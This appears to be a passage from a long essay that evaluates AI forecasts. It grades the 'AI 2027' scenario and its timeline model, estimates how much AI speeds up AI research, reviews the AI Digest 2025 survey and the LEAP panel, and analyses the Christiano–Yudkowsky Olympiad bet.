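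The explosion begins about 21 months into the scenario, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and superintelligence would follow by mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computation and staff and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. The two grades are not fully comparable because the later one left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and so excluded the miss on SWE-bench. Leaving out old predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but a grade of the scenario's whole record would need to include that miss.

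The August grading also reports two clear failures. In a chapter called "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power by mid-2026, which apparently has not happened. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey, although the graders suspect that they chose a poor measure.

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), had been more generous, concluding that the predictions for August had come true in September. It used a SWE-bench score of 82%, which a model reached by making several attempts in parallel, so the same prediction missed narrowly instead of by ten points. Readers objected that a month is a long delay for a prediction made only four months ahead. Progress that takes five months instead of four is running at 80% of the predicted pace, which would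 add about half a year to a two-year forecast.

### Why pace cannot test the mechanism

The central claim of "AI 2027" is that AI will speed up AI research and that the faster research will produce better AI. The grades for 2025 hardly test this. If AI made research 1.2 times as fast that year, research would have been only a sixth slower without it. That difference is smaller than the gap between 65% and 84%, the two figures the graders got by averaging the same predictions in different ways.

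A world in which the feedback loop never takes off would therefore have looked almost the same so far. One sceptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* said their technical expectations would differ seriously from the scenario only from 2027, when its agents no longer need people to run the research, so the scenario's good marks for 2025 do not count against that view.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above the threshold where the feedback is stronger, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. But progress can be rapid below the threshold, for example because companies buy more chips, and the feedback can pass it before anyone sees progress accelerate. The speed of progress is therefore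 a poor guide to whether the feedback is this strong, so a grader has to measure the speed-up of research itself.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the available estimates. The next table combines some of them with figures from the AI Futures Project and from Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

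| Evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's randomised trial with open-source developers, early-2025 tools | Below 1: tasks took longer with AI |
| A later METR study | 1.04–1.2, which METR thinks is too low |
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4–2, self-reported |
| Redwood Research's estimate for engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.4 at the start of 2026, then 1.6 |
| Anthropic's survey of its staff, April 2026 | About 4, self-reported |

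The estimates cover different people and tasks, but the controlled studies give much lower figures than the surveys. METR suspects that its later study missed some of the benefit because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Surveys probably overstate the benefit, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure of 4 is very likely too high.

These figures concern the work of engineers and other staff, so none of them measures what the scenario predicted. Its 1.5 and 1.9 refer to AI software research as a whole, which also needs computation for experiments. If engineers write code twice as fast but wait just as long for their experiments to run, research speeds up by less than a factor of two.

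A labour speed-up can be roughly converted into a research speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training AI models went on researchers' salaries. They also show that, if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals the percentage rise in output from a 1% increase in that input. With a share of one-third, a 1% gain in labour productivity raises research output by about 0.33%, and a labour speed-up of s becomes a research speed-up of s^(1/3).

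| Labour speed-up | Research speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1.6 (Redwood Research's estimate) | 1.2 |
| 3.4 | 1.5 (the scenario, early 2026) |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 1.6 |
| 6.9 | 1.9 (the scenario, end of 2026) |

By this calculation, only Anthropic's self-reported figure would have put research on the scenario's schedule in the first half of 2026. The one-third share is old and the true relationship is probably less simple, but a larger share for computation would increase the shortfall.

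The AI Futures Project's own grading also found the research speed-up behind schedule, in one version at just 17% of the predicted pace. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting level. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial, and they overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers.

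As an invented example, suppose the authors believed that the speed-up was 1.2 in early 2025 and would be 1.5 a year later, but it really rose from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from their starting point, it rose by 0.05 out of an expected 0.3, a pace of 17%. Measured from the true starting point, it rose by 0.25, a pace of 83%. The authors would have overestimated how much AI was helping but been nearly right about how quickly that help was growing. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had believed it to be in early 2025, which puts the quantity that drives their scenario most of a year behind.

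### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also asked how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computation. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition is

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. They set r to 1 because efficiency and effort had both roughly tripled each year. The effect of algorithms on capability, c, is about 6.5, so a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises the index by 6.5 points. The last factor, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

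Nobody has measured e directly, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, the gain would be only 9% per point (4^(1/16) is 1.09). To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to increase nearly 12-fold over the same 16 points.

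The result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, the same input that caused most of the problems in Bio Anchors. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. At tenfold, with the same growth in research effort, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. A fourfold gain would pass that threshold, but a twofold gain (4% per point) would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

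The feedback loop is still too weak, but this does not contradict *AI 2027*, because the scenario's explosion only begins in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. The test of the scenario is how quickly the speed-up grows.

The AI Futures Project now bases its forecasts mainly on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates the current speed-up at 2x and assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He expects a company to prefer AI to its human programmers once the speed-up reaches 20x. For that, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date in spring 2028. If the current speed-up is really 1.2x, reaching 20x takes 33 months.

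The doubling time is the weakest part. It relies largely on two surveys at Anthropic, which gave 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following April. The earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later is a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth could come from differences in who answered and how Anthropic summarised the answers.

### A curve that forces an early date

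*AI 2027* came with a technical appendix that forecast when AI would be able to do the coding work of AI research faster and more cheaply than people. Many readers had taken the scenario seriously because of this modelling. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique arguing that the model had little support from either data or theory.

One of its methods extended METR's measurements of time horizons. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The horizon was 15 minutes when the forecast began, and in the model it first doubled in 4.5 months. Each forecaster gave a probability of roughly 40% to a future in which every later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

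The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The answer never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. The horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long it takes to reach 256 hours, about six weeks of work.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
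|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 1 second | 19.8 | 89 months | 39 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.8 | 206 months | 45 months |

An AI system that could only do 15-nanosecond tasks would need 17 years with a constant doubling time, but with the accelerating curve it arrives only 16 months later than a system that starts at 15 minutes. When a reader reran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the model also included slower curves.

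In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi defended the model while accepting that it breaks when it starts from values as low as 15 nanoseconds. He argued that this did not matter because the acceleration was meant to begin at about AI's 2025 level. He also found it plausible that doublings get easier, since anyone who can sustain a project for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for two.

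This answers the nanosecond example but not the larger difficulty. The choice of a 10% reduction largely decided the date, and the forecasters had entered it as a single value with no range, the same fault that Hobbhahn found in Cotra's model. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both matched the past equally well, but for 2030 one gave a horizon of a few months and the other an infinite one. The forecasters therefore had to use their own judgment to choose between them.

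Another of titotal's objections concerned the model's separate formula for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up research. Applied to past years, the formula implied that AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had added only 3–30%. This conflict between the formula and the forecaster's own estimate could be found before anyone compared the forecast with events.

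Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the errors and promised corrections. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not show their model's typical output. They kept the accelerating curve because they thought going from 100 years to 1,000 should be much easier than going from one day to ten, and they defended using judgment where data were lacking. They still considered their model the least bad one available. Lifland's revised version used a range for the size of the acceleration and gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

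In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that METR's time horizons were moving at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph that readers had seen. Grading against the corrected curve alone gives the forecaster a better mark than the published forecast deserves.

By August 2026, the authors had moved closer to titotal's position. They wrote that using time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend, which can change the forecast enormously. They added two other methods, based on the coding speed-up and on revenue, and gave the speed-up the most weight. All three methods produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate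 teams, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

Lifland distrusted the original model from the start. Its median forecast for superhuman coders was December 2028, but he moved his own to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He named no particular error when he made the adjustment, but titotal's findings show that his general reason for it was sound.

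### When "right but late" should count

If the events of *AI 2027* arrive in 2029, its authors will be able to say that they were wrong only about the timing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this kind of argument in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. Many experts whose forecasts failed defended the beliefs behind them. Some said that they had been almost right; those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that the event was still coming and that they were only off on timing. Experts whose forecasts had succeeded were much less inclined to say that they had almost been wrong.

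Such a defence can be true. A forecaster who predicts an event for 2027 and sees it happen in 2028 has usually understood more than one who said it would never happen. But a forecaster can defend any forecast indefinitely by saying "not yet", so a grader needs some way to tell when that defence is no longer valid.

A workable rule is to pass a late forecast only if the delay is within a limit set before the deadline and the events its stated mechanism requires have also happened by their delayed dates. The limit should be a ratio, such as 50% longer than the original forecast period, because a month's delay matters more in a four-month forecast than in a ten-year one. The second condition prevents a forecaster from passing just because revenue and benchmark scores rose, since they would have risen anyway.

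The AI Futures Project's method satisfies only part of this. The project compares the scenario with events, checks whether things are "roughly on track", and then lengthens or shortens the remaining timeline. It did well to publish measurable predictions and a pace for each, but it did not say how slow the pace would have to be before it gave up the scenario instead of rescheduling it.

Their forecasts also show why a limit is needed. In mid-2025, Kokotajlo's median for superhuman coders was 2028, about three years away. In February 2026, his median for a similar milestone, full coding automation, was 2029, still about three years away. The forecasts moved slightly earlier again by August, so they did not follow Platt's law, under which strong AI is always thirty years away. But if the date had kept receding by a year every year, each revision would have looked reasonable on its own.

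A grader can set a fair test for the mechanism now. The scenario gives a 1.9-fold research speed-up for the end of 2026, which at 75% of the scenario's pace is due in about August 2027. The test should measure the speed of research as a whole, preferably through controlled experiments inside AI companies, and not employees' impressions of how fast they code. If the speed-up is still near 1.2 at that date, the scenario will have failed on its central claim, even if revenue is ahead of schedule and new models keep setting records.

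## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

A few months before *AI 2027* appeared, several hundred people, many with an outlook similar to its authors', forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Some also explained their reasoning, so readers can compare it with their results.

The website AI Digest ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Most heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so the sample was self-selected.

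Epoch AI, which analysed the results after the year ended, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Although 73% had worked or studied in AI, four in five of those had five years' experience or less. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Cotra and Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 Matthews praised, came third and 14th.

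### Forecasts and results

Five questions asked for the best score on benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | Best score shown in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 matches an expert's solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
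| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The other questions concerned OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, the companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) and public opinion.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rise to medium? | 60% | Yes |
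| Will its rating for model autonomy rise to medium? | 65% | Yes |
| Will its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rise to high? | 30% | Yes |
| Will its rating for persuasion rise to high? | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

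The median forecasts for the three risk ratings with a result have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. Without the question about weapons, the average is 0.14. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but Epoch AI later listed it as a yes.

### Good medians from mixed forecasts

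The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but partly because the errors of early and late respondents cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model midway through the survey and reported a score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. Respondents who had already answered gave a median below 24% for the end of 2025, so o3 had passed their forecast before the year began. Those who answered after the announcement guessed slightly too high.

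The announcement of o3 also affected the rankings. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall but eighth of the 138 people who answered before the announcement. Anyone who happened to answer in January had better evidence, which is a form of evidential luck.

More than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, compared with 58% for revenue. The benchmark figure is close to the intended 80%, but the 684 ranges behind it were checked against only five results, which may themselves be related, so they don't count as 684 separate tests.

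### Why respondents missed on benchmarks

Only a few dozen respondents published reasons with their forecasts. Epoch AI's analyst found two likely explanations for why the median Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents said the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate from its existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because these might make a model look capable of cyberattacks and attract scrutiny. In fact, the top score came from Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks.

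Readers could not have found another cause of the error in the rationales. The survey gave 35% as the best score so far because its organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast implied a rise of 27 points. Adding 27 points to the correct starting score gives 72%, which would have halved the error.

Respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points. They argued that the benchmark's coding problems suited reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that companies were tuning their models for it. Some added that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of their curve. The analyst judged all these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that the score hadn't come closer to 90%.

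Some respondents argued from o3's announced score of 72%, which was a weaker basis than the analyst recognized. OpenAI had given o3 five attempts at each problem, but the survey counted only single attempts, and the best eligible score in December 2024 was about 62%. The analyst also doubted that faulty test problems had held scores down, because estimates put their share at 5–10%. If the true share is higher, the respondents may have understood the progress well and misjudged only the highest achievable score.

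Pessimists about OSWorld thought language models would struggle with tasks that involved images, while optimists thought companies would solve the engineering problems with enough effort. The optimists were closer, but the analyst points out that a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, which few people seem to have known. A respondent who forecast 70% because they expected models to learn to interpret screens could therefore have been right by luck. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

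The clearest faulty reasoning concerned biological and other weapons. Many respondents gave a low probability that a model would meet OpenAI's definition of high risk, because they thought AI would struggle to devise truly novel threats. The analyst thinks they were right about that. But a model could also meet the definition by giving enough help to someone with only basic training, and the respondents underestimated how likely that was.

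### Why they missed on revenue

Actual revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8-fold, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion.

As with Cybench, the survey's starting figure was too low. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was $4.7 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times that amount. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, so in proportional terms the old figure accounts for roughly half of the error, and underestimated growth accounts for the rest.

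The analyst read 33 rationales to see whether respondents had confused annualised revenue with full-year revenue. Nine were clearly about annualised revenue, two were clearly about full-year revenue, and 22 were too vague to tell. Some respondents wrote only that they were extrapolating previous trends.

That phrase could support very different forecasts. The survey listed OpenAI's revenue as $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024. It listed Anthropic's as $0.1 billion in September 2023, with a projected $1 billion by the end of 2024. Extending both companies' growth at those rates gives about $25 billion for December 2025, much closer to the result than the median forecast was. But OpenAI's revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and a respondent who extended that trend would have forecast far less. Graders can't judge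 a rationale like this unless the respondent states which figures they extrapolated.

### Which reasons held up

The respondents' forecast for revenue was too low, and their forecast for public concern was about three times too high. Neither a general tendency to exaggerate about AI nor general caution explains both errors. This pattern makes it possible to test some of their reasons across several questions.

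The forecasters' account of benchmark progress held up best. They expected companies to keep working on measurable skills and scores to keep rising quickly, and this happened on all five benchmarks.

The idea that companies would hide alarming results led respondents to underestimate the Cybench result and perhaps the weapons rating. The analyst notes that the same incentive applied to OpenAI's other risk ratings, yet the median respondent still thought the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings would probably rise. If respondents believed in this incentive, they considered it in only some of their forecasts.

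A few people forecast that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the top problem, because they expected job losses and safety fears to cause a surge of concern. There was no such surge in 2025. However, the poll counts only people who name technology as the top problem, so it could miss a large rise in milder worry.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expressed a popular view of AI progress when he wrote that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI's analyst thinks the survey largely supports this, except that revenue grew faster than even this optimistic group of respondents expected. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, since customers may pay for tools before they know how much the tools help.

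The respondents thus knew more about how benchmark scores would rise than about what effects would follow. Forecasts of when AI will transform the world depend heavily on those effects.

### Did the results favour early dates?

The AI Futures Project observed that the respondents were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that human-level AI was on track for 2030, their median date. But it also reported that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 had forecast about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the same naive argument would also support the later dates.

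Epoch AI gives average benchmark scores of −0.014 for the people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and +0.059 for the rest. Higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate overall. People can also expect rapid gains on benchmarks while thinking that benchmarks are weak evidence about human-level AI. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A year of good benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

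When a group claims that events have vindicated it, readers should ask whether its opponents predicted something different. The AI Digest survey included few real sceptics, and most respondents who gave later dates for human-level AI still expected it in the 2030s, so readers can compare only people with fairly similar views.

The records of three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names are more informative. They came 10th, 16th and 41st. Compared with other respondents, they did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than the median forecast. A general tendency to predict fast change would have helped only on Cybench. But the staff chose whether to be named, and each of the three did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was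 in charge of resolving the questions.

### Graders who know the outcome

Epoch AI's analyst read the rationales after the results were known. Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that knowing the results could affect how sound the reasoning looked. A grader who knows that a forecast failed will also look harder for mistakes. The analyst searched the Cybench rationales for what "went wrong" but did not search the FrontierMath rationales for bad reasons behind good forecasts.

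The analyst called the median OSWorld forecast of 60% "fairly close" when the recorded result was 66.3%. A later correction raised the result to 72.6%, doubling the error, but the description stayed the same.

However, the analyst did not always judge reasoning by results, and defended the reasoning on SWE-bench Verified even though the forecast missed. The analyst also examined an error of their own. In May 2025, they had expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% reasonable. They blamed the error on trusting the benchmark's difficulty levels too much and overreacting to o3. These explanations are plausible, but the analyst would have had little reason to look for them if the score had been 60%.

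Forecasters can also misremember their own reasons once they know the result. When Cotra reviewed her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she at first thought her revenue prediction of about $17 billion had missed because she had taken the question to mean total revenue for 2025. She did have that misconception, and total revenue was very close to $17 billion, so she seemed to have accurately forecast the wrong quantity. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth factor. That figure was annualised, so her forecast was annualised too, and it was too low. A note of the calculation, written at the time, would have shown how she reached her answer.

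Graders can find some errors without knowing any results. According to the survey's materials, the highest possible average score on RE-Bench was about 1.82, but some respondents forecast higher scores. In her review, Cotra predicts revenue of $110 billion for December 2026 and calls this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times her figure for December 2025. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion.

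Organisers could also ask people to grade the rationales before the questions resolve. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey in January 2026, on subjects including benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Its forecasts cover the whole of 2026, so graders could still do this before the final results are in.

Bosse (2026) took a different approach, having AI systems answer 1,417 forecasting questions about past events using a fixed collection of 15 million documents. Bosse then built a forecaster whose Brier score was 0.011 better than any single system's and used it to evaluate their reasoning. The better forecaster differed mainly in how it analysed its own blind spots and considered rare, drastic events. With this method, the result of a single question doesn't decide how the reasoning on it is graded, but results are still needed to establish which forecaster is better.

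### A panel that collects reasons every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, collects far more reasoning than the AI Digest survey did. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts and an analysis of 1.7 million words of rationales from all participants. The experts' rationales averaged 92 words. Superforecasters tended to write more, with 47% of their rationales longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

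People can make similar forecasts for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which experts' median forecast was that leading AI companies would be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. Some forecasters attributed high valuations and the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring more people. If the $20 million forecast comes true, both groups will score equally well. Revenue per employee would help show which group was right, because agents should raise it but a bubble would not necessarily do so.

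Even a well-explained forecast may be about a different question from the one readers have in mind. LEAP asked participants whether the average panelist in 2030 would say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Their answers can be scored in 2030, but each answer depends on both how fast the participant expects progress to be and how well they expect the panel to judge it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that participants probably misread the question and that the LEAP team reported their answers as direct forecasts of progress. The team corrected the wording of its report but said the main findings were unaffected.

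Summaries of rationales can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says a blog post about a later LEAP survey lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in how people present superforecasters' views.

Early evidence suggests that the panel expected too little progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the 14% forecast corresponds to about two. The experts were badly wrong about when a model would score 33%, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about AI's general ability.

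The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a similar surprise in spring 2026. Participants predicted what METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That one model covered most of the expected rise with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

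The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the people who were most accurate on questions like these and see what they believe about other topics. The AI Digest survey is a reason for caution, because respondents who disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive could forecast benchmarks about equally well. LEAP's larger collection of rationales could help if researchers check whether the most accurate participants also gave reasons that turned out to be correct.

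## Disagreements turned into tests in advance: an Olympiad bet and a list of cruxes

Someone who grades a rationale after the event has to guess what would have counted against it. Forecasters who disagree can avoid this by agreeing in advance on an observation that would change their minds and writing down how much it would change them. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did this in early 2022, when they recorded a bet on a mathematics contest. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to do something similar for the risk that AI will destroy humanity.

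### A bet between two views of progress

The bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six difficult problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later took as exactly 16%. They staked credibility rather than money.

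The bet reflected a disagreement about how AI would develop. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, in which abilities improve step by step wherever many people are working on them, and companies invest heavily in AI before it transforms the world. Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and left more room for sudden jumps. He said the world economy was more likely to double within four years if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. A leap from weak theorem-proving programs to Olympiad gold in under four years should be surprising if progress is smooth, and less so if jumps are common.

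However, the numbers depended only loosely on these views. Christiano wrote that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had received little investment, so the bet would be a weak test of extending trends or of smooth progress in crowded fields. His 8% came largely from studying the exam. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, and some problems can be solved mechanically. Over four Olympiads, AI might get an easy year. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of them. Yudkowsky had spent less time on his number and said he would have to think more before he was confident.

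They also looked for an event Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would take a comparable risk, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

### How AI reached gold

In 2024, Google reached the silver-medal standard by solving four problems, mainly with AlphaProof. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* describes AlphaProof as a specialised system that produces formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. Christiano had given bronze or silver a probability of perhaps 20% and had said that neither would change his views, so nobody earned credit for this result.

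In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems, just enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and could submit only one answer to each problem. In a statement reproduced on Redwood Research's blog, OpenAI stressed that its model was a language model and "not a specific formal math system", though it used new research techniques.

The models' solutions were sometimes roundabout. In one problem, about lines covering a triangular grid, a person can see that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach that smaller problem.

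Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little new ability. Most years have two hard problems, but 2025 had only one. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated its difficulty at 50, and neither company's model solved it. He rated the other five at 25 or lower. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 a Google language model had solved one rated 30 from a similar US contest. The main advance was in reliability, because the new models got five proofs right at the first attempt without a logical gap.

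Whether this sequence shows smooth progress depends on which systems one compares. AI as a whole improved fairly gradually at contest mathematics, with silver a year before gold and a partial success two months before gold. General language models improved much more quickly. None did well at first on the US contest in March 2025, so they went from failure to gold in about four months, though Epoch AI's analyst thought that the March models already had much of what they needed.

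Christiano had warned that AI might win gold at the Olympiad in a lucky year without being able to solve the hardest problems, and this happened in 2025.

A commenter on his post, who had been a juror for a contest of similar difficulty, came even closer. Using the 2015 problems as an example, the juror wrote that an AI might score 35 points out of 42 while being nowhere near able to solve the last problem, in combinatorics. Ten years later, the models scored 35 points and failed on the last problem, again in combinatorics. But the juror had imagined a dedicated program with built-in solvers for geometry and certain kinds of equations, whereas a general language model reached the same score by a different method.

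### What a two-to-one result is worth

One party to the bet had said on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that they would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI had solved enough problems for gold. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky's number by two to one, or one bit of evidence. A reader who had trusted the two numbers equally should now put 67% on Yudkowsky's. If AI had failed to win gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's number by only 1.1 to 1 (92% divided by 84%), or about an eighth of a bit, and the reader would have put 52% on it.

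Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano forecast the result well. Their Brier scores were 0.71 and 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did about as badly as Christiano. Another commenter gave 30% and scored 0.49, better than all of them. When asked why the estimate was so high, the commenter offered only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought.

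A bet between two low probabilities also produces little evidence on average. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, his expected gain from the bet was

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits.

He would have needed about 20 independent bets of this kind to expect one bit of evidence in his favour. Christiano acknowledged that such updates are slow and that a larger set of bets would have been better.

Even one bit, or a doubling of relative weight, may be too much credit for Yudkowsky's view of AI. Christiano's post originally suggested that readers who had weighted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if AI won gold, but Christiano only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if it did not. A commenter objected that neither had put much effort into the question and proposed ratios of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. According to another comment, the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man,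 whereas readers want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano agreed that the doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote.

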